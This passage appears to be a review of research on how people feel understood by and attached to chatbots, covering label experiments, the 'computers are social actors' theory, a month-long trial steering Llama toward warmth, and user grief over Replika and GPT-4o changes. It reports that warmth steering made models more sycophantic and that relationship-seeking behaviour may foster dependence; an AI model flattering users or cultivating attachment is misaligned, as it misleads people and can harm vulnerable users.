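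*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean-language statistics course, re-analyses the study's open data and shows which ratings the label lowered most. The label accounted for 6.0% of the variation in how heard people felt and 7.7% in how connected they felt to the responder, but only 1.4% in how accurately they thought the reply had captured what they said. People seem more willing to accept that a machine understood what they said than to feel close to it.

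Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, found a similar pattern in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all of the replies, and only the labels differed. Participants rated the same kind of reply as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written it, and it left them with more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across different language models, reply lengths and delays. It came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, such as "I feel your pain", and less from replies that described the participant's situation, such as "You're torn between two duties".

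Participants who received a reply labelled as human found it less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar effect in an experiment in which 1,050 people rated medical advice. They found the advice more empathic when it was labelled as written by a human than when it was labelled as written by AI (d = 0.27). Advice attributed to both a human and AI was rated no more empathic than advice attributed to AI alone.

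The two effects do not cancel out in every experiment. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside raters preferred the AI's replies even when they were labeled as AI. But outside raters judge how a reply reads, and may not feel what its recipient feels.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In the first three studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at a parent's house to find that he had died in his sleep, and picked a reply from a "human" or an "AI" deck. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should answer each. The researchers then sent them real replies to two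 of these situations, each labelled with its true source. If a participant had chosen both sources, one reply came from a person and the other from ChatGPT.

Across the four studies, people chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, yet they felt more heard when they had chosen the AI. The gap was 0.84 points on a seven-point scale in the second study, where undergraduate assistants had written the human replies. It fell to 0.21 in the third, which used high-quality human replies, including some by trained crisis responders, and was 0.26 in the fourth. How well AI does in such comparisons depends heavily on how good the human replies are. The AI replies also did not consistently feel more authentic than the better human replies or make people feel more connected to the responder.

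All of these human writers were strangers who each sent a single message. Close friends draw on years of shared history when they reply, and people can also judge a partner over a whole conversation. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants talked for 20 minutes with Replika or with another person. The chatbot's conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants found the human partners more responsive and more likeable. A chatbot gives its attention to everyone who downloads the app, and Smith and colleagues suggest that people value attention more from someone who could have withheld it.

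*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. The label penalty could shrink, though. USC Marshall reports that it was smaller among people with more positive attitudes to AI. Familiarity might make more people's attitudes positive, but nobody in these studies received replies for long enough to test this.

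### Are computers social actors?

Knowing that a partner is a machine may weaken the feeling of being understood without ending it. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued that people respond socially to computers automatically, which could explain why the feeling persists. They reasoned that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, and mostly other people, behaved socially, so a computer that gives social signals should set off the same reactions, whatever its user knows about computers. In their words, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" theory.

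Responding socially to a computer differs from ordinary anthropomorphism, which Nass and Reeves took to be a conscious belief that an object has human qualities. Their participants had no such belief. *Talking body*, a study of artificial agents with bodies and voices, reports experiments by Nass and others in which people liked a computer better when researchers told them it was their teammate, and preferred computers that flattered them.

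The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers, since people tend to judge an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer asks for the evaluation. Nass and colleagues had students work through 20 facts about American culture on a computer, which then tested them and displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Each group had about ten students. Those who answered on the same computer were more positive, averaging 5.6 on the researchers' index compared with 4.5 for those who used the other machine.

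In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants. Both groups averaged 5.7 (d = −0.03). In the 1994 study, answers given on the same computer had also varied less between students. Nass and colleagues took this as a sign of white lies, but Heyselaar found no such difference. Few students in the early 1990s had used a computer that gave praise, and Heyselaar concludes that people treat only new kinds of technology as social.

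The failed replication has more than one possible explanation. Heyselaar points out that people now assume computers share data, so participants may have been polite on both machines. Both groups did score close to the polite group of 1994 rather than the frank one, which fits this explanation, but students in another country thirty years later might use the scale differently. The original result might also have been a fluke, which is more likely with such small groups.

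Other results count against the claim that people treat machines just as they treat each other. *One size fits all?*, a 2026 study, found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people in a task designed to measure consideration. Some researchers have revised the theory to allow for experience. They propose that people who often use such systems gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them, as *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* explains.

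Neither the original experiment nor the replication settles how people respond to chatbots. The 1994 experiment kept social signals to a minimum. The computer called itself "this computer", never said "I" and never mentioned feelings. A chatbot says "I", names the user's emotion and responds to what they just wrote. Heyselaar's result undermines the claim that almost any interactive machine triggers social reactions in everyone, but stronger signals might still do so.

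Heyselaar predicts that chatbots, too, will stop seeming social as they become familiar. Wenger and colleagues planned their fourth study in June 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and its participants still felt more heard by AI than by strangers. This is some evidence against the prediction, though feeling heard is a different reaction from politeness.

### "It cannot care" and "I feel cared for"

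People generally regard AI as unable to feel or care, as Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note in a study of social support. Many users of companion apps agree but still feel cared for. Smith and colleagues call this state "dual consciousness", a term from earlier research. They quote a Replika user who knows "in the back of my head" that the companion is an AI and an app, but says "she does genuinely make me happy".

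Users can say "It cannot care" and "I feel cared for" without necessarily contradicting themselves, because the first is a belief about the chatbot and the second describes their own state. Similarly, a reader can cry over a character in a novel without thinking that the character exists.

Questionnaires sometimes blur this difference. Birnbaum and colleagues asked about the partner, with items such as "The robot was aware of what I am thinking and feeling", while Wenger and colleagues asked mainly about the effect of the message, with items such as "Reading this response makes me feel cared for". Someone who is certain that chatbots have no inner life could reject the first statement and agree with the second, so high scores for feeling heard don't show that people have been fooled.

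Smith and colleagues describe a model in which people process an exchange with a machine in two stages. In the first, which is automatic, the exchange feels much like one with a person. In the second, the user reflects that the partner is a machine, and the feeling of connection weakens. In this model, some people skip the second stage, especially those who are lonely and want company.

The label experiments fit this account reasonably well, because a label prompts people to think about the machine and reduces the feeling of being understood without removing it. But a general dislike of AI would also lower the ratings. Wenger and colleagues raise this possibility, which would explain why the label lowers ratings less among people who like AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how much people reflect while keeping the label the same.

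People's judgements of effort suggest that they keep applying human standards to a partner they know is artificial. In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the human writers had. They also felt more heard when they saw more effort, whoever the author was. Between people, effort shows that the recipient is worth the trouble, but a chatbot makes no such effort when it writes a longer or kinder message. Some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person because the question made no sense otherwise, and others may not have thought about it.

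This double awareness can also break down. Chatbots sometimes give scripted or nonsensical replies, which Smith and colleagues report are especially jarring for users who have been ignoring the machine's limits. Users may then feel unsupported and disconnected.

Some of the comfort may not depend on the partner. Ovsyannikova and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both describe an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings to a partner for 25 minutes. Their mood and sense of the relationship improved equally whether they thought the partner was a chatbot or a person. Putting a worry into words may help by itself, in which case users could be crediting the chatbot with relief they partly produced themselves.

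### Chatbots that disclose things about themselves

Friends usually take turns confiding in each other. A chatbot has no childhood or job to confide about, but it can produce sentences that look like confidences. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 300,000 messages from a four-week study of ChatGPT, in which the text version disclosed about as much as the human participants did.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly people can respond to such confidences. The study recruited 492 German university students for what appeared to be a live text conversation with another student or an AI, though the partner's answers had been written in advance. Each student answered eight questions and read the partner's answers to the same questions. Some students got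 small talk, and others got personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. Six real people had written half of the partners' answers, and PaLM 2, an early Google language model, had written the rest in the roles of six invented students.

Participants then showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each pair overlapping more than the last. When everyone believed the partner was human, participants who discussed personal questions felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to real people (3.85). With small talk, there was no reliable difference. The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24). But the comparison of answers covered only six human and six AI partners, so something else about those characters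 might explain the result.

The answers already existed, so the partner could not respond to anything a participant wrote. Nobody named or validated the participants' feelings, yet closeness rose by about a point on the nine-point scale. The intimacy process model explains closeness through responses to disclosure, so it doesn't directly account for this rise. Participants may have felt trusted, or may have liked people who seemed open. A partner who confides in the user can apparently create some closeness without paying the user any attention.

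Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both kinds of author, but closeness still rose during these conversations. Participants also wrote less when they thought they were talking to an AI, about 182 words compared with 198 when they thought it was a person, and those who wrote more felt closer. The label may therefore weaken the loop at the start, because people who expect less from a partner tell it less.

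Smith and colleagues' review includes two experiments that varied what chatbots disclosed. One lasted three weeks and compared a chatbot disclosing nothing about itself, a little or a lot. The chatbot's disclosures led users to reveal more about themselves and to see the relationship as more intimate. Birnbaum and colleagues' sessions were too tightly scripted to show this step of the model.

In the other experiment, participants discussed something stressful with a chatbot that validated their feelings, disclosed something about itself, or did both. Their stress fell most when the chatbot did both. For the woman who failed her driving test, "I felt sad when I read it" might add to the comfort of a reply that has already recognised how she feels, but it would probably help her less on its own.

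## How the amount of warmth changes attachment over weeks of use

Most of the experiments on feeling understood lasted less than an hour, but attachment is by definition a lasting bond. To learn how the effects of warmth change over time, researchers need to have people talk to warmer and colder versions of the same machine for weeks. Few studies have done this. The largest, by Kirk and colleagues, found that a warm model's appeal faded over a month while users' sadness at parting from it grew.

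### An early month-long trial

In the early 2000s, Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, tested an animated exercise adviser called Laura on 101 adults who wanted to be more active. One group recorded their exercise and read advice. The others also talked to Laura every day for a month, choosing their lines from menus. For some of them, Laura made small talk and jokes, sympathised when they felt unwell, referred back to earlier conversations and seemed to move closer to the screen. The rest used a plain version that gave the same health advice without these behaviours.

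Participants rated their emotional bond with Laura on a seven-point scale borrowed from psychotherapy research. The warm version scored 4.51 after a week and 4.64 near the end of the month, compared with 4.30 and 4.33 for the plain one. The gap was small but did not shrink between the two ratings. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make statistical significance easier to reach. On the last day, 69% of the warm group chose the most sentimental farewell on the menu ("Take care Laura, I'll miss you"), compared with 35% of the plain group. Three people, all from the warm group, pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

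However, the warm group exercised no more than the others. Most interviewees also found the conversations repetitive at some point, which annoyed them. The warmth fooled few users. In *Towards Caring Machines*, Bickmore and Picard report that one participant, when asked whether Laura really cared, replied, "Yes, as much as a computer can care."

Language models don't repeat themselves as Laura's scripts did, but their warmth is harder to control. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. One was instructed not to be empathetic, one had ordinary instructions, and one had an extra component for recognising and answering signs of distress. Participants struggled to tell them apart, and often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging. Their step counts rose more with the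 empathetic versions, but 13 people are too few to rule out chance. A trial of warmth needs versions that differ clearly throughout.

### Steering vectors

Kirk and colleagues solved this problem by changing the model's internal workings instead of its instructions. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through a series of layers before it produces the next word. Some character traits correspond to a particular direction in these numbers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes how to find one by recording the activations when the model shows a trait and when it doesn't, then taking the difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model is writing strengthens the trait. Researchers call the technique steering, and the list of numbers they add is a steering vector.

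Kirk and colleagues found their vector by training. They generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it at the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internals anyone can modify. If h stands for the activations at that layer and v for the vector, the steered model continues its calculation with

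h + λv

The multiplier λ, or dose, sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +0.5 they add half a copy of the vector. At +1 they add one copy, and the model becomes warm, sociable and eager for a relationship. At −1 they subtract one copy, and it becomes cold and formal.

Steering the model gave finer control than prompting. When another language model graded the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10, each whole step in λ raised the score by 2.39 points. Equivalent steps in written instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Users can also get a prompted model to abandon its instructions, for example by asking it to act more like a tool. Such requests changed the prompted models' scores by about four points and the steered model's by less than a quarter of a point, although the researchers ran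 this check at doses of ±1.5, stronger than any they used in the trials. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the steered model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and about equally coherent throughout.

The vector also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so people who liked the warmer models may have liked being agreed with.

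### The trials

The main trial ran in spring 2025. Its 2,028 participants were to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, for a fixed wage. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1) and to one of two kinds of topic. Half discussed emotional topics from their own lives, such as their health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy. The researchers also gave half of the participants a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, and gave the rest one that started afresh each day. Of the 1,996 people who talked to the model at least once, 1,820 reached the final day, and dropout did not depend on which version they had.

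Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up questionnaire about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may differ from those who sign up for an hour, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

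Most of the results compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones and leave out the unsteered model, so a difference could mean that warmth raised a rating, that coldness lowered it, or both. The table gives these differences for participants who talked to the model all month.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
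| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

### A moderate dose appeals most

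Users rated the model most engaging and likeable at a warmth dose of +0.5, and less so at +1. Separation distress, the view of the model as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at a moderate dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They suggest that a model that gushes or claims to have lived through things goes beyond what users will accept from a machine. The trial tested only five doses, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

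The advantage of the warm models also shrank. Participants found them 11 points more engaging than the cold models in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the cold models, and the rest came from people tiring of warmth.

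Participants judged warm and cold models equally helpful throughout. A designer could apparently make a general assistant much less warm without users finding it less useful, at least for conversations like these. Some users would enjoy it less, mostly in the first weeks.

### Feeling understood and missing the model

Warm models affected attachment most through perceived understanding, which combined ratings of statements such as "I felt that the AI really understands me". Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week across all levels of warmth, and slightly faster with warm models. This difference would have narrowed the gap between warm and cold models by only about two points by the fourth week, so people still felt considerably more understood by the warm ones.

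Separation distress, by contrast, increased. At the end of each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose somewhat faster with warmer models, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

In the intimacy process model, people grow closer to a partner because they feel understood. Participants in this study felt less understood each week, yet sadder to stop. Kirk and colleagues conclude that warm models create a desire for company but don't satisfy it with a growing sense of understanding. They point out that the excitement also fades in a healthy human relationship, but the bond deepens and benefits both people.

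Distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, which makes this conclusion less certain. Attachment theory predicts something like this, because the attachment system responds to the threat of separation, and a bond might go unnoticed until then. But distress rose with the cold models too. Some participants may simply have been sorry that an interesting, paid routine was ending, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

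A single question about sadness is also only a proxy for separation distress. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets out stricter criteria, under which researchers should record distress at an actual interruption, confirm that the person seeks contact voluntarily, and check over at least a few weeks that the relationship outlasts the novelty. The participants did face actual interruptions, each weekend and at the end of the study. But they talked to the model because the researchers paid them to, and four weeks is hardly long enough for the novelty to wear off.

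### The topic mattered more than memory

Conversation topic affected some of these outcomes more than the model's warmth did. Reliance, which covered acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed their emotional lives than among those who debated policy. That difference was about three times the effect of warmth, and it grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People who discussed emotional topics also became more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and the difference from the policy group more than doubled over the month. But they rated the model 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group did.

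Memory had much less effect. Participants clearly noticed it, rating how well the model seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. But memory had no reliable effect on most measures, including wellbeing and how much participants liked the model. It did make the model seem 3 points more like a friend and AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious.

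The dose combined many cues, and memory was the only attunement cue that the trial varied separately. The result suggests that recalling personal details contributes little on its own, perhaps partly because a warm manner can pass for memory. Among participants whose model remembered nothing, those with warm models rated theirs 13 points more personalised. The woman who failed her driving test might need only a reply that sounds like it comes from someone who knows her.

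### Choosing to say goodbye

People may be unreliable judges of their own attachment, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. Of those who took part, 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who finished immediately.

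Many of these goodbyes could be simple politeness. People who had only one session were given the same choice, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, or a rate of roughly 28%. If about 28% of people say goodbye to a chatbot they have just met, politeness may explain more than half of the goodbyes after a month.

People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm model, but they often said goodbye to the coldest one too, so the warm and cold models did not differ reliably on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models, perhaps because it answered a kind farewell with a formal one.

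### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret the opposite trends in appeal and distress using a distinction from research on addiction. "Liking" is the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting" is the drive to seek it again. They usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other. A smoker, for example, may no longer enjoy most cigarettes but still go out in the rain to buy more.

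The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants found the model, and wanting by their separation distress. They then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, which produced four profiles.

| Liking | Wanting | Name of the profile | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
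| Rose | Fell | Decoupled satiation | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | Decoupled dependency | 23.0% |

The last group is the worrying one, since these people became sadder to stop even as they enjoyed the conversations less. Warm models made this profile more common. The researchers express the increase as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected:

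number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

There was one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm model rather than a cold one, or about 4.3 per 100. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm model fitted the profile, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. Emotional topics had a similar effect. Compared with people who had neither a warm model nor emotional topics, those who had both had one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 per 100.

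In these figures, "harm" means fitting the profile, and nobody checked whether these people had difficulty stopping or neglected anything else. Because the classification depends on the direction of change, a slight rise in sadness with a slight fall in enjoyment counts as dependency. About a fifth of people fitted the profile even with a cold model, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from ordinary variation or the approaching end of the study. The researchers also used one-sided tests, and the result for warmth would be borderline on a two-sided test.

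Sadness at the end of something is also a doubtful measure of wanting more of it, since people can be sorry that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. The question about future AI companionship is a closer measure. Warm models raised scores on it by 5.8 points, and emotional conversations raised them by 7.5. A single session with either had no reliable effect a month later, so repeated use seems to matter. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on a 28-day trial of ChatGPT, also reports that emotional support from AI shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to receive it.

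Gausen (2025) describes the pattern as "addiction-like" in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute. Several of Kirk's co-authors work at the institute, but Kirk and colleagues are more cautious. In severe addiction, people pursue something despite serious harm, and larger doses typically strengthen dependence. In the trial, the largest dose of warmth put people off, and the researchers found no clear harm to wellbeing from warmth. They think a better comparison may be heavy use of social media, which can take time away from sleep, exercise or friends. The trial did not measure whether the chatbot did this.

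### No gain in wellbeing

Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warm models affected neither score. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so an average effect of any practical size is unlikely over four weeks. Warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

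People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, though they did not randomise the comparison with the one-session group, on which this depends. A daily argument about policy may have been more stimulating than another conversation about worries.

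An average over the general population can also hide larger effects on a few people. Most of these participants had not sought out a companion, and ten minutes a day is far less than some companion-app users spend. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked more closely at loneliness and dependence in another month-long trial.

### What users carry over to other chatbots

After a month with a warm model, participants thought that AI systems in general, not just the one they had used, seemed more conscious. They were also slightly more inclined to believe that these systems really are conscious, though most still did not believe it. A single session had no reliable effect on this belief, so it appears to change gradually. Participants came to see the model as a friend faster, within the first week, and this view then stayed about the same.

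Habits from one chatbot may shape how people respond to the next. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI about their companions. Of these, 110 then talked once a week for four weeks to an unfamiliar chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on GPT-4.1 with a short instruction to act as a companion that listens, and had no backstory or designed personality.

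In the first week, users rated Study Bot about the same as their own companions on most measures. Their ratings of Study Bot fell on 16 of 22 measures in the second week and began to recover in the third. On a seven-point scale, attachment to Study Bot was 0.30 points below attachment to their own companion in the first week, 0.79 in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth. Users who rated their own companions highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly. Hwang and colleagues infer that users first bring their existing expectations to the new chatbot, then notice the differences, and then start to build a relationship with it.

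Dropout might explain the recovery, since only 84 of the 110 users were left by the fourth week, and those who disliked Study Bot may have been the most likely to leave. Users still found it much more replaceable than their own companions. The study had no group of people without a companion, so it can't show how much of the early attachment came from previous experience. But it does suggest that people who already have a companion can begin to get attached to a chatbot that lacks an elaborate human persona.

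### Models are becoming warmer

Kirk and colleagues also measured relationship-seeking behaviour in existing models. They gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The typical 2025 model behaved like the steered Llama at a dose of about 0.28, slightly more than halfway from Llama's ordinary behaviour to the dose that produced the most attachment.

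The trend is based on single replies graded by a machine, although relationships develop over many exchanges, and it doesn't cover models released since. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused it by training models on people's approval of brief conversations. In their own trial, warmth made a model 11 points more engaging to participants after one session but only 4 points more after a month, a decline that a developer testing a single session would have missed.

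## Whether the bond with a chatbot is attachment

In the month-long trial of warm and cold models, people grew sadder about having to stop talking to them, but this sadness is only one of the four markers of an attachment bond. Researchers disagree about whether any chatbot users show all four. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps do. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues conclude in a critical review that existing studies do not establish this (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*). Both sides use the same four markers, so they disagree mainly about how much evidence each marker needs.

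### The case for unusually strong attachment

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they provoke attachment behaviour especially strongly. De Freitas argues that they combine features that other attachment figures have only in part. In the table, a tick means that De Freitas considers a feature at least partly characteristic of that kind of figure.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | People | AI companions |
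|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to what the individual does | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Appears to understand the individual's emotions | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Seems to have an inner life | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tends to affirm the individual's feelings | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unlikely to criticise or reject | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Seems to need care | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The last row belongs to a separate argument, that companion apps also appeal to users' wish to look after others.

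AI companions have all seven features and people have five, but this doesn't show that users bond more strongly with companions than with people. De Freitas chose the features, and people would do better on a list that included physical touch, years of shared experience or a personal stake in the relationship. The table also gives every feature equal weight. ChatGPT replies to what users write, is always available and rarely criticises them, yet its users feel less close to it than to any of the people in their lives. A chatbot can therefore have many of the features without being an attachment figure.

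De Freitas also uses "attachment" broadly, accepting that people can be attached to celebrities and even to objects. By that definition, some people are very likely attached to chatbots. It is harder to tell whether chatbots do for their users what a parent or partner does.

### Seeking closeness

People seek out an attachment figure even when they have no practical reason to, and they do so more when something threatens them. The best evidence that people do this with chatbots would be usage records showing that they turn to one particular chatbot after bad news, even when a friend or another chatbot is just as easy to reach.

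The available evidence is less direct. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, for minutes or hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked to it at lunch or before bed. This could reflect attachment, as when someone texts a partner throughout the day, or just habit, as when someone keeps checking the news. In *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, Petrova (2025) reports on research that found the bond rests more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

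Surveys of how close people feel to their companions give stronger results. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 101 Replika users from Reddit rated eight relationships, ranging from a stranger to a close family member and including a favourite app and brand. They rated their satisfaction with each one and how much they could count on it when things went wrong, and chose a picture of two overlapping circles to show how close it felt. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three measures, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika.

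These were committed users, 72% of whom paid for a monthly subscription. They also felt about as close to apps and brands as to their colleagues and acquaintances, which suggests that their human relationships were unusually distant. When the researchers asked ChatGPT users similar questions, the assistant ranked below every human relationship.

Most people who try AI companionship don't report a bond. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a survey in the United States and Britain in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had used chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

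### Losing a companion

Companies change and withdraw chatbots without asking their users, which lets researchers study separation distress outside the laboratory. Unhappiness alone is weak evidence of attachment, because people also complain when a supermarket stops selling their favourite biscuits. If users are attached, their distress should be about losing a particular companion. It should ease when that companion comes back, and an equally good substitute should not end it.

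In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". Some users described the change as sexual rejection or heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

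In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to the earlier model GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Many users found the new model colder.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared the two events in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. People in both groups wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

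The Replika reaction was stronger, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika users also had no warning, and they lost a sexual partner's responses rather than a friendly tone, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the strength of the bond.

In their 2024 preprint, which covers only Replika, the researchers found that negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the reaction. The preprint's daily counts imply that negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of all posts, a smaller rise than in the published study, perhaps because the researchers classified posts differently.

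Software had labelled many of the posts as sad, so two of the researchers read 100 of them to check what they were about. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and that 40 attributed it to losing the companion altogether. Others were about changes short of a total loss.

Many users also reacted as dissatisfied customers. After the update, 321 posts mentioned the word "refund", up from 3 before it, and 63 mentioned mental health concerns, up from 4. A person can mourn a companion and also want their money back. In *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*, Ingram quotes a Reddit post about GPT-4o with 10,000 upvotes that calls the model's removal a "bait-and-switch" and also says that the model helped the writer through depression.

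De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion had ceased to exist, and then to imagine the same of a pet and of a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. Participants rated their disappointment first, so that they would not express it through the questions about mourning, and then rated whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning.

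Replika users expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app (75 out of 100 for each), but they expected to mourn Replika more. They rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Replika scored higher than every other technology and lower only than the pet. This is the clearest evidence that users expect something other than ordinary disappointment. But these ratings are predictions, and people often overestimate how badly a loss will affect them. The participants also came from Replika's official online communities, where enthusiasts gather.

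### What exactly users lose

In two further experiments, the researchers tested whether people mourn because they feel the companion is no longer the same individual. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made the companion cold and uninterested in them. Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 for the unchanged companion and 51 for the cold one. It fell to 39 when users could go back to the earlier version.

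The other experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements. Some users imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language, and their mourning averaged 21, compared with 14 when nothing changed. Others imagined that it could now talk with over 8,000 users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. Their mourning averaged 40, although they agreed that the new version was technically more capable. Users seem to want a companion that is interested in them in particular, which fits attachment theory better than it fits the loss of a useful product. But these users were judging a short description of an event that hadn't happened.

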